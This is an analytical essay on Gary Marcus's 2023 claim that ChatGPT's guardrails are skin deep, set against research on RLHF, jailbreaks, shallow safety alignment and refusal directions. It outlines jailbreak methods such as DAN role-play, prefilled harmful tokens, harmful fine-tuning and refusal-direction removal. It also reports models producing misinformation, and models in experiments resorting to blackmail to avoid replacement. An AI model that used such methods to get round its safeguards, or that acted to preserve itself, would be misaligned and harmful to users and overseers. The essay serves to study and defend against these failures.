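# Gary Marcus's "Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness": are chatbot guardrails only skin deep?

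## What did Marcus argue, and on what evidence?

*Inside the Heart of ChatGPT’s Darkness* is a short essay that Gary Marcus published in his Substack newsletter on 11 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT was released. He argues that the measures meant to keep ChatGPT from producing harmful text are a superficial layer on a system with no grasp of right and wrong. His evidence is harmful text that users had got ChatGPT to write. Marcus is a cognitive psychologist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent sceptic about current AI. He also led Uber's AI labs from 2016 to 2017, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023).

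Philip Rubin's *AI Reading List* dates the essay to 11 February and its sequel to 12 February. That fits the essay's postscript, where Marcus promised the sequel for "tomorrow". The essay appeared no later than 12 February, because the web developer Baldur Bjarnason quoted it that day in a web note with the same title, *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT’s Darkness*.

ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text by training on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. A base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, will therefore continue a racist rant about as readily as a recipe. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful output, whether the developer trains them into the model or adds them around it. A jailbreak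 is an input that gets a model to produce what its guardrails are meant to prevent.

Marcus compares ChatGPT with two earlier systems that embarrassed their makers. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it a day later. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's head of research had apologised by the end of that week for Tay's "offensive and hurtful tweets". Meta's Galactica, a language model for scientists trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers, lasted three days in November 2022. (Marcus gives 16 to 18 November, but both dates look a day late. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* dates the launch to the 15th, and VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) dates the withdrawal to the 17th.) Marcus writes that Galactica produced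 garbage with almost no effort from the user, including text on the supposed benefits of antisemitism. ChatGPT refused most such requests, enough that Elon Musk complained about its "wokeness".

Marcus's comparison of ChatGPT with Galactica and Tay is looser than he suggests, because neither contrast isolates the effect of the guardrails. VentureBeat attributes Galactica's withdrawal to an outcry over hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, which are a different failure from toxicity. Tay came from an earlier generation of technology.

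### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse

Marcus attributes ChatGPT's better behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI had published its version of the method in March 2022, for a related model, InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3 in three steps.

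They first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to users' prompts, and trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next they had the model produce between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked these from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. From the comparisons the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They tuned it so that the gap between two scores matches the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

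$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, people should prefer each answer half the time. If answer A scores two points higher, they should prefer it about 88% of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the model's choices drift from those it learned in the first step, because too much optimization for the score leads to answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

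For the largest InstructGPT model, imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. The layer is thin in that narrow sense, but a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

OpenAI gave the contractors written instructions that covered harmful output, but the training does not give the model those rules. The model learns about harmful output from examples and rankings. For InstructGPT these did not favour refusal, because the contractors put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness during training. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when instructed to be toxic it was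 much worse. Ouyang and colleagues described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that it trained ChatGPT with the same methods but somewhat different data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies taken from their chats with the model, and OpenAI repeated the process several times. This time OpenAI did want refusals, so it included safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. It warned in the same post that ChatGPT would still "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". OpenAI also ran a separate filter, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content.

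### The examples

Three people supplied most of the evidence in the essay, nearly all of it as screenshots. Shira Eisenberg, who had been red-teaming ChatGPT (deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses), sent Marcus a series of violent replies that she thought should have triggered the chatbot's stock refusal. Roman Semenov had posted a jailbreak on Twitter that made ChatGPT answer in streams of profanity, and the post had nearly 4 million views by the time Marcus wrote.

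Marcus gives the most space to Shawn Oakley, a software engineer who had been sending him examples for a month. Oakley's examples were less profane and arguably more worrying. He had got ChatGPT to write conspiracy theories about major political figures and a good deal of medical misinformation, some of it about vaccines and citing nonexistent studies. One of his experiments used "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), a fictional character that users had ChatGPT play to get around its refusals. Marcus describes Oakley's prompts as "quite involved" and declines to give his full techniques.

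### The claims

The essay mixes what Marcus had seen, what he took to be the cause, and what he expected to happen. It makes six claims, which need very different kinds of evidence.

1. ChatGPT's guardrails work most of the time but are "only skin deep". Two rates would test this: how often ChatGPT answers a plainly harmful request, and how often it answers the same request in disguise.
2. The guardrails run on similarity between sequences of words, with no moral understanding behind them. This is about mechanism, so outputs bear on it only indirectly.
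3. OpenAI will patch the published failures, the patches will be superficial, and people will soon find new jailbreaks.
4. No finite amount of data will align such systems with human beings.
5. OpenAI's secrecy about its method and data makes the situation worse, and so does the near absence of government regulation.
6. People will use ChatGPT and other language models to produce misinformation "at massive scale", for propaganda, troll farms and rings of fake websites.

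### What the screenshots could and could not establish

No one disputed that failures existed, since OpenAI had conceded this on the day of release. The screenshots showed how severe the failures could be, and that such failures were still easy to find after what Marcus calls two months of intensive study and remediation.

Readers of the essay could not tell, though, how many attempts each screenshot took. This matters more with ChatGPT than with ordinary software, because OpenAI had warned that changing a prompt's wording slightly, or simply sending the same prompt again, could change the answer. Where Marcus withheld the prompts, readers also could not see how much of the vile content was already in the request. He had a decent reason for withholding them, since publishing a working method would make it available to everyone, but it meant that no one else could repeat the test.

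Better numbers existed by then. Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, which first appeared in January, had tested the ChatGPT version of 15 December 2022. They wrote 100 requests that it should refuse, and it answered 2 of them. When they tried jailbreaks on the other 98, it answered 95. These results closely match Marcus's first claim.

A second pair of numbers from the same work is just as dramatic but deserves less weight. About 0.5% of ChatGPT's outputs were toxic on ordinary prompts, compared with 42 of 43 when it played fictional characters. But T5, an older Google model without ChatGPT's safety training, produced toxic outputs only 0.9% of the time on the ordinary prompts, so ChatGPT's low rate is poor evidence that its guardrails were preventing much toxicity. For the role-play, the researchers picked characters known for rudeness and explicitly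 asked for toxic lines, so a fairly mild insult could count as a failure.

The 100-request test has weaknesses too. Two of the researchers both wrote the requests and judged the answers, OpenAI was changing the model over those months, and Zhuo and colleagues grant that critics might not find their evaluation settings rigorous enough. Still, a stricter protocol could not close the gap between 2 in 100 and 95 in 98. These figures measure what happened when somebody set out to cause a failure, so they don't show how often ordinary users met harmful text.

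### From failures to causes

Marcus infers from these failures that ChatGPT has no concept of harm, and they give his inference some support. If ChatGPT refused requests because they resembled harmful requests in its training data, then disguising a harmful request in different wording should get past the refusal, and it did. OpenAI's admission that slight rephrasing could change an answer also supports his inference.

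Another explanation fits the screenshots equally well. A model might detect that a request is harmful and comply anyway, because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse. The InstructGPT results give this some support. Learning to follow instructions made that model produce more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to, and it would be odd to conclude that it had lost a moral concept GPT-3 possessed. The training method doesn't settle the question either. The reward model scores whole answers given whole prompts, and nothing in the formula limits it to matching words or guarantees that it learns anything deeper. Distinguishing the two explanations requires experiments on the models themselves, which Marcus did not have.

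One result in Ouyang and colleagues counts against the cruder version of his account. Over 96% of their training data was in English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, where few of the words overlap, though it often wrote its answer in English. Something more abstract than word similarity seems to have carried over, if unreliably. (Whether refusals carry over as well as obedience does is a separate question.)

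The same result is also relevant to the claim about finite data. Every training set is finite, so the claim, taken literally, means that no kind of training can align a model. No collection of screenshots could establish that. A weaker reading is that developers cannot gather enough examples to cover every way of asking for something harmful. That is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how far a model generalises from its training examples, which is an empirical question. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make a stronger case for pessimism in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

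They list problems they think can't be solved within RLHF, including that people judge difficult work badly and that a model can win approval by misleading the people who rate it. More data of the same kind would not help with either. They recommend putting other safety measures around RLHF, a much less bleak conclusion than Marcus's.

Marcus's prediction about patches was the easiest to check, and an early test mostly supported it. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (November 2023) reports that a jailbreak from earlier research no longer worked, probably because OpenAI had fixed it, but that newer ones circulating online did work. It also describes such prompts as easy to identify and patch, and unlikely to harm ordinary users. Even if his prediction always held, it would not prove his point about moral understanding, because people keep finding new holes in most software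 after old ones are patched.

### The Kenyan workers and OpenAI's secrecy

Marcus fairly describes Kenyan workers as underpaid people who judged some of ChatGPT's data. He later says they created the training data on which RLHF depends, which does not match the reporting.

Three weeks before the essay, TIME published Perrigo's (2023) investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Perrigo found that about three dozen workers at the outsourcing firm Sama had labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, and the four TIME interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. OpenAI confirmed that the labels contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove toxic text from training data. Perrigo does not report that the workers ranked a chatbot's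 answers.

OpenAI hired the people who did the ranking for InstructGPT through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and most of them lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. Nineteen of them answered a survey about their backgrounds, and none of the nationalities listed was Kenyan. OpenAI published no such survey for the trainers who worked on ChatGPT's conversations, so some of them could have been Kenyan.

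Marcus writes that RLHF was the only thing keeping ChatGPT from being more toxic. But OpenAI also had a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones, and the Kenyan workers were helping to build such a tool. A jailbreak that succeeded in February 2023 got past all of OpenAI's safeguards, so we can't tell from it how much of the failure was due to RLHF.

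Marcus was half right about secrecy. He calls the algorithm "only hinted at", but OpenAI had published the formulas, main settings and excerpts from the contractor instructions for InstructGPT, and had said that ChatGPT used the same methods. It had not released ChatGPT's conversations or rankings, which an outsider would need in order to see what the model had learned to refuse. Casper and colleagues later called for companies to disclose such details. As for regulation, US senators were still hearing arguments in May about whether the country needed a new federal agency for AI.

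Marcus's forecast of mass misinformation rests mainly on Oakley's screenshots, which show that ChatGPT could write misinformation, including invented studies. Spreading it on a large scale also requires someone to want the text, automate its production and find readers for it. Marcus gives no figures on any of this and leaves the economics of fake websites to the sequel. The effort that went into Oakley's prompts doesn't much weaken the forecast, because people can reuse a jailbreak once someone has invented it, and Semenov's had already reached an audience of millions.

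## How was the essay received, and what became of its forecast?

The essay seems to have drawn few direct responses. Readers praised it in the comments, one of them wanted language models banned from the internet, and Bjarnason posted his one-line quotation. Most of the other traceable references come from Marcus himself, who returned to the essay three times in the next three months.

Marcus published the promised sequel first, and the computing magazine Communications of the ACM reposted it. Later in February he used the essay to help explain the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. On 16 May he linked to it in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. TIME printed his remarks as *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, in which he describes himself as someone who "genuinely loves AI" but is increasingly worried.

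Ali Borji may have borrowed from the essay without naming it. A later version of his *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023) has an ethics section that the 13 February version lacks. Borji begins the section by saying that ChatGPT seldom expresses overt racism and usually refuses requests for antisemitism or blatant falsehoods. Marcus makes the same three points in the same order, in similar words. Borji's reference list does not include the essay, though he cites a collection of ChatGPT errors that Marcus ran with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Many of Borji's other credits are bare hyperlinks, so one of them may lead to the essay.

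### Marcus on Bing

Bing's chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology but misbehaved far more readily than ChatGPT. Within days of its release, it professed love to a New York Times reporter and disparaged his marriage. In *Why is Bing so reckless?*, Marcus starts from four explanations by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Microsoft might have released a new model without guardrails, found the filter too annoying for a search engine, switched it off to learn what would go wrong, or relied on written instructions instead. Marcus adds a fifth possibility, that Microsoft put its existing RLHF guardrails on a newer model and they didn't work. He compares this with a DeepMind system that played Atari games at record levels but failed when someone moved the paddle a few pixels.

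RLHF adjusts the language model itself, so it is misleading for Marcus to treat it as a module that sits on top. It also means that the retraining he calls "very bad news" is a normal part of building a new model. But Marcus is right that good behaviour in one model does not guarantee good behaviour in its successor, and he wanted companies to test each new version before release, as drug makers must.

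### Two earlier versions of the argument

Ten days before the essay appeared, the legal and security site Lawfare published a more informative test by Eve Gaumond, a graduate student at Laval University, and Benjamin Wittes, the site's editor in chief. *It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023) includes most of their conversations with ChatGPT, so readers can see how much of the offensive content came from the user.

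Gaumond and Wittes began testing ChatGPT in December 2022. Wittes asked for antisemitic poems and mostly got lectures about treating people as individuals. Gaumond asked for a song with a condescending title about a clever woman, and ChatGPT kept writing anthems to women's strength. On her seventh prompt, it wrote one in which the heroine could not keep up with the men. By the next morning it had returned to uplifting endings, and she couldn't get it to change them. She then asked for a story about a German train driver in 1942. In ChatGPT's version, he carried troops, supplies and civilians, and the story never mentioned Jews, even after a heavy hint. Gaumond and Wittes remarked that a Holocaust denier might be proud of the result, which they blamed on the guardrails.

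About a month later Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for a podcast. Its answers described firm rules against writing anything containing the phrase in Gaumond's title, any speech about Jews in the voice of the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, or anything that trivialised the Holocaust. Gaumond tested each rule, and ChatGPT broke them all. She needed two attempts to get another sexist song. ChatGPT refused a direct request for the Himmler speech but wrote it as a film scene when she asked indirectly. It also retold a massacre of Jews as a children's story, which the pair found too offensive to print. It refused to write a worse version, and then refused to repeat the original.

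The Himmler scene is the weakest of these results, because the speech is a historical document and a screenwriter could have a legitimate reason to want it. The children's story is much harder to excuse. The interview also shows that ChatGPT's account of its own rules did not reliably predict what it would write, which is consistent with Marcus's view that it was not reasoning from values.

Another detail suits his view less well. ChatGPT followed both the second song and the children's story with a note criticising what it had just written. If the model produced those notes, it could recognise the problem and had written the text anyway, as one would expect if its training to obey outweighed its training to refuse. (Gaumond and Wittes could not tell whether human moderators had a hand in it.)

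They also raise a difficulty that Marcus leaves out. By the second round ChatGPT would mention Jewish passengers on the trains, which made it more accurate. But because it would now discuss the Holocaust, Gaumond could get it to trivialise the subject. A developer who tightens the guardrails to prevent outputs like the children's story may therefore get a chatbot that distorts history.

Scott Alexander had made a good part of Marcus's case in December 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argued that RLHF doesn't work very well, and he had a number to offer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. It had to find and penalise 6,000 bad responses to halve the rate at which the model produced them. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, without its ever reaching zero. On that guess, the failure rate after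 $n$ corrections would be

$$f(n)=f(0)\times 2^{-n/6000}$$

and 60,000 corrections would cut failures about a thousandfold. This is a good deal more hopeful than Marcus's claim that no finite amount of data will do, especially as Alexander expected OpenAI to collect far more than 6,000 examples. It is also an extrapolation from a single halving, and people hunting for jailbreaks would go straight for whatever failures were left.

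Alexander also complained that RLHF pursues conflicting goals. Penalising unhelpful answers can make a model invent things, penalising inventions can make it more offensive, and so on. Even so, he expected OpenAI to solve its immediate public relations problem. He thought that in months or years chatbots might reach the usual level of computer security, where an intelligence agency "and a few obsessives" can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended.

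Marcus expected patches to stay superficial, while Alexander thought enough of them could add up to something serviceable. Alexander worried instead about a later system, either one for which a single failure would be disastrous or one clever enough to behave well only while people were watching.

### The other side

On 16 February, five days after the essay, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a statement about ChatGPT's behaviour. It does not mention Marcus, and much of it concerns political bias. In it, OpenAI accepts that many complaints were valid, calls its training process "imperfect" and admits that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it shouldn't have and sometimes complied when it should have refused.

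OpenAI took nearly the opposite view to Marcus on finite data. It could not predict every request, so it gave its reviewers broad categories and examples, and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. It also addressed part of his complaint about secrecy by publishing its reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics, though not the ratings themselves. It promised better default behaviour, more public input and a version of ChatGPT that users could customise within limits, and was exploring outside audits. Apart from the audits, these plans seem unlikely to have helped against someone determined to break the guardrails.

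Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working with OpenAI on ways to mark AI-written text, challenged the critics more directly in *Should GPT exist?*. He was responding mainly to the outrage over Bing, but he mentioned Marcus for asking what Microsoft knew and when, a question he associated more with deadly chemical spills than with a cheeky chatbot. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, he wrote, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He feared that if critics called every rude or false reply a "dangerous alignment failure", the public would stop taking AI safety seriously. He wanted to keep the term for cases where somebody suffers actual harm, or gets actual help with something like propaganda or fraud.

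Marcus had forecast propaganda and fake websites, so by Aaronson's standard his forecast would be a serious matter if it came true, unlike a screenshot of something vile that nobody had used.

Aaronson also struggled to understand how people could call GPT both unimpressive and terrifying. Marcus's sequel gives a good answer, which is that the people who run content farms don't care about errors, so mediocre text can do plenty of damage if it costs almost nothing to produce.

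Someone who works hard to get vile text out of a chatbot is arguably responsible for it. Alexander describes the coverage of each new chatbot as a game in which journalists trick it into saying something racist and then report that it is racist. A jailbreak may also yield little of use. Borji got past a refusal by disguising a question about stealing cars, but the reply contained no usable method and shifted to advice about preventing theft.

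This is a fair objection to the idea that ChatGPT endangered its ordinary users, who had little reason to look for jailbreaks. But it misses Marcus's main concern, which was deliberate misuse by people who want harmful text to use on others. Gaumond and Wittes gave a similar reason for their test, that plenty of bigots would find mass-producing hate speech fun and profitable. Blaming the propagandist doesn't settle how hard OpenAI should have made it to produce propaganda. The objection also fits Bing badly, since by Marcus's account that chatbot misbehaved very quickly, while ChatGPT usually needed a jailbreak.

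### Did the flood of misinformation arrive?

Marcus had already warned in Scientific American that systems like ChatGPT could create "an avalanche of misinformation". The sequel explains the financial motive for producing it. His example is a ring of fake websites claiming that the actor Mayim Bialek sold cannabis-based gummies. She spoke out against the hoax in March 2022, but Marcus still found some of the sites online eleven months later. Such sites make money from advertisements and scams, and they link to one another to raise their search rankings artificially. People had written this material by hand for years, but Marcus expected language models to make it so cheap to produce that it might become the biggest threat Google had ever faced.

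The evidence in the sequel is thin. Most of the Bialek sites were about a year old, and Marcus did not know whether a language model had written any of them. He had repeatedly asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, what fraction of the misinformation Meta removed came from language models. LeCun never answered, which Marcus took as a hint that there might well be a problem. But LeCun could have had other reasons for not answering, such as not knowing.

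The forecast also has less to do with guardrails than the essay suggests. Content farms need bland articles and fake reviews, which they can usually get without a jailbreak. Borji found that ChatGPT only occasionally declined to write a negative review of a business. Even perfect guardrails against hatred and violence would not block most of this material.

Marcus was right about volume. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in May 2023 that it had found 49 sites written almost entirely by AI. By May 2025 it had counted more than 1,200. Some of the growth may come from NewsGuard looking harder, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a steep rise. The count does not measure how many people read the sites.

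The evidence that this content reached many people is much weaker. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. That December, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms around the year's major elections, which is roughly the statistic Marcus had asked LeCun for. Both companies had an interest in sounding reassuring, and Meta's figure leaves out any AI content that the fact-checkers missed or did not recognise as AI. Still, a figure that low would be surprising if AI text had swamped those elections.

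Experimental evidence about effects on belief is more worrying. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had Americans read propaganda articles written by GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT. About 44% of readers then agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 24% of people who had read no article and 47% of those who had read the human-written original. So even a 2020 model could write text that persuaded people who read it. For the influence operations that OpenAI caught, finding readers seems to have been harder than writing persuasive text. All of this evidence predates the much stronger models of 2026, so it can't rule out a larger effect since.

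Google survived, and according to Mind Matters' *AI*, an article about Marcus's assessment of ChatGPT two years after its release, the company's share of web search had not fallen much. This is only weak evidence against the sequel, because fake websites pollute the results of every search engine, and Google could keep its share while search got worse for everybody.

### Marcus in 2025

By June 2025 Marcus was worrying less about what people would do with a chatbot's text and more about what language models would do once companies connected them to other systems. In *LLMs*, Marcus (2025) argues that developers still cannot control these models and that the problem "is not getting better". He writes that Anthropic explicitly instructs its chatbot Claude not to help anyone build biological weapons, but that a bit of jailbreaking can readily get it to do so. He also cites Anthropic's experiments,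 in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Marcus acknowledges that Anthropic had not seen this behavior in real use.

His evidence has the same weakness as it did in 2023. To show that control isn't improving, he would need a failure rate measured over time, but he mostly offers alarming examples. He concedes in passing that a newer kind of model, such as OpenAI's o3, would probably behave "markedly better" in one of the conversations he presents as typical.

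Marcus's remedy has changed since 2023, when he took his case to the Senate. Two years later he saw four options: keep adding data and hope for the best, shut language models down until someone solves the problem, make companies liable for major harms, or build something else. He gave a shutdown almost no chance, and he thought the industry had too much sway for the United States to impose liability any time soon. His remaining hope was for alternatives to language models, built on more transparent designs that follow human instructions better. These did not yet exist, and he complained that few people wanted to fund them.

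## Is safety training really shallow?

Marcus had to guess how ChatGPT worked internally from its outputs. Five months after his essay, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in how developers train chatbots.

Safety training can fail because of competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that the chatbot cannot refuse without breaking a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text, and the chatbot often complies. Safety training can also fail because of mismatched generalization. A base model learns from far more varied text than safety training covers, so a chatbot may understand a request in an unusual form, such as a text encoding, without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

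Wei and colleagues built attacks on these two principles and tried them on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. GPT-4 answered one of the requests when asked plainly, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. The best attack on GPT-4 got an answer 94% of the time, and the best attack on Claude did so 84% of the time. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. One of the simpler attacks, which restricted the wording of the answer so that a refusal was hard to phrase, worked on GPT-4 for a quarter of the requests. When the researchers reversed the restrictions, it never worked, which is good evidence that the conflict between instructions was responsible and not just the oddness of the prompt.

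Some of their results closely resemble Marcus's prediction about patches. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But it also refused a harmless request in the same format, and it remained highly vulnerable to other attacks. Greater capability didn't help by itself either. Encoded requests failed against GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't read them, while GPT-4 could read them and sometimes obeyed.

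A model could fail in either of these ways and still have a concept of harm. Competing objectives is a more detailed version of the rival explanation, that a model detects the harm and complies anyway. Mismatched generalization supports the weaker reading of Marcus's claim about finite data, that developers can't collect examples of every way to ask for something harmful.

A theorem gave the stronger reading some support. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. The length at which such a prompt is guaranteed to exist grows only with the logarithm of the behaviour's rarity. They assume that the model is a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, that the ill-behaved part acts badly whatever the prompt, and that the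 parts write differently enough for a prompt to favour one of them.

Using values that Wolf and colleagues estimated for one Llama 2 model, making a behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the prompt guaranteed to produce it by only about a third of a sentence. This is a bleak result if the theorem's assumptions hold. But nobody can check them by separating a real model into its well-behaved and badly behaved components, and Wolf and colleagues used specially trained models as stand-ins. The theorem also doesn't rule out training that removes a behaviour altogether.

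### A few tokens deep

Wei and colleagues could test GPT-4 and Claude only from the outside. With open models, though, anyone can compare the safety-trained version with the base model it came from. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to start a refusal.

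When given 330 harmful instructions, the chat versions of both models opened about 96% of their answers with one of a few stock refusal phrases. So Qi and colleagues tried starting the base models' answers with a refusal phrase. Without the phrase, base Llama gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and base Gemma 85.4%. With it, the rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Base models have evidently learned to continue a refusal once it has started, so safety training can get most of its effect just by teaching a model to begin with one.

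To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chat model's probability that token $i$ comes next, and $q_i$ is the base model's probability for the same token. The result is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

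Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two next tokens are possible, one that leads towards refusing and one that leads towards complying. At the start of the answer the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the base model the reverse:

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx 3.74 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) Further into a harmful answer, the chat model gives 0.60 and 0.40, and the base model 0.55 and 0.45:

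$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.55}+0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.45}\approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

The two models' predictions diverge some 700 times more at the first token than at the later one. Qi and colleagues made the same comparison on ready-made harmful answers to the 330 instructions. For both Llama and Gemma, the chat and base models diverged much more over the first few tokens than afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

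The training methods explain why safety training can be shallow. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token, so training can make the answer very unlikely by lowering only the first probability. The example answers people write for training don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. RLHF scores only answers the model produces itself, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

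Shallow alignment also explains several known weaknesses. When the researchers started Llama's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued with harmful text 42% of the time. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and changed its behavior most on the first few tokens. In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated this kind of attack but penalized changes to the model's behavior, strictly for the first five tokens and loosely for the rest. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Protecting mainly the first five tokens preserved most of the safety training, which strongly supports the claim that it is shallow.

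Their main remedy was to write the missing examples. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with the opening of a harmful answer, up to 100 tokens long, followed by a refusal, but left out the harmful opening in half the cases. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep it useful. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on the 330 instructions.

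| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Starting the answer with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a computer-optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

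For these models, "only skin deep" was almost literally true. But the remedy is some evidence against Marcus's pessimism about patches and data. Just 256 examples of the right kind helped against attacks that look nothing like them. Optimised strings still worked nearly one time in five, though, and harmful retraining could still break the model's guardrails. Qi and colleagues also warn that attackers might adapt to the new defence.

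### Do models represent harm?

Shallow alignment describes how a model responds to a harmful request, but Marcus also made a claim about what the model understands. He said the guardrails rely on similarity between sequences of words. To test this, researchers can look at the model's internal state, a long list of numbers for each token that the model updates layer by layer. They average these lists over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is called a direction, and adding it to the model's state, known as "steering", shows how it affects the model's behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal, and removing it stops the model from refusing.

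Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that this direction mostly doesn't represent harm. They examined the internal states of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at two points, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input, which comes a few formatting tokens later. Harmfulness and refusal can be told apart when a model makes a mistake, either by accepting a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. When a model went on to accept a harmful request, its state at the end of the instruction still resembled its state for other harmful requests, so it had registered the harm. By the end of the input, its state resembled that for other accepted requests.

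To test for causation, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at no. The second result is weaker evidence than the first. When a reader on the online forum LessWrong asked what counts as refusal if "no" is one of the two permitted answers, the researchers replied that the refusal direction may work by directly eliciting refusal words. If so, steering along it would favour "no" however the model judged the request.

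Researchers found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. They used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for a purpose-built safeguard classifier. The harmfulness signal also remained after a model was retrained to accept harmful instructions.

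Later work on small open models mostly agrees. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the same structure across five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that the harmfulness signal stays easier to read than the refusal signal during attacks spread over several messages, though the two are only "partially distinct".

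In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used snapshots released by the developer of OLMo-3-7B to track when the model's representation of moral content appeared during training. It was nearly complete before any safety training began. Later training rotated it once, by about 40 degrees, and otherwise left it unchanged. The finished model's refusal direction was largely new. The base model's nearest equivalent had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to it, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Deleting the refusal direction cut refusals on his test set from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgments.

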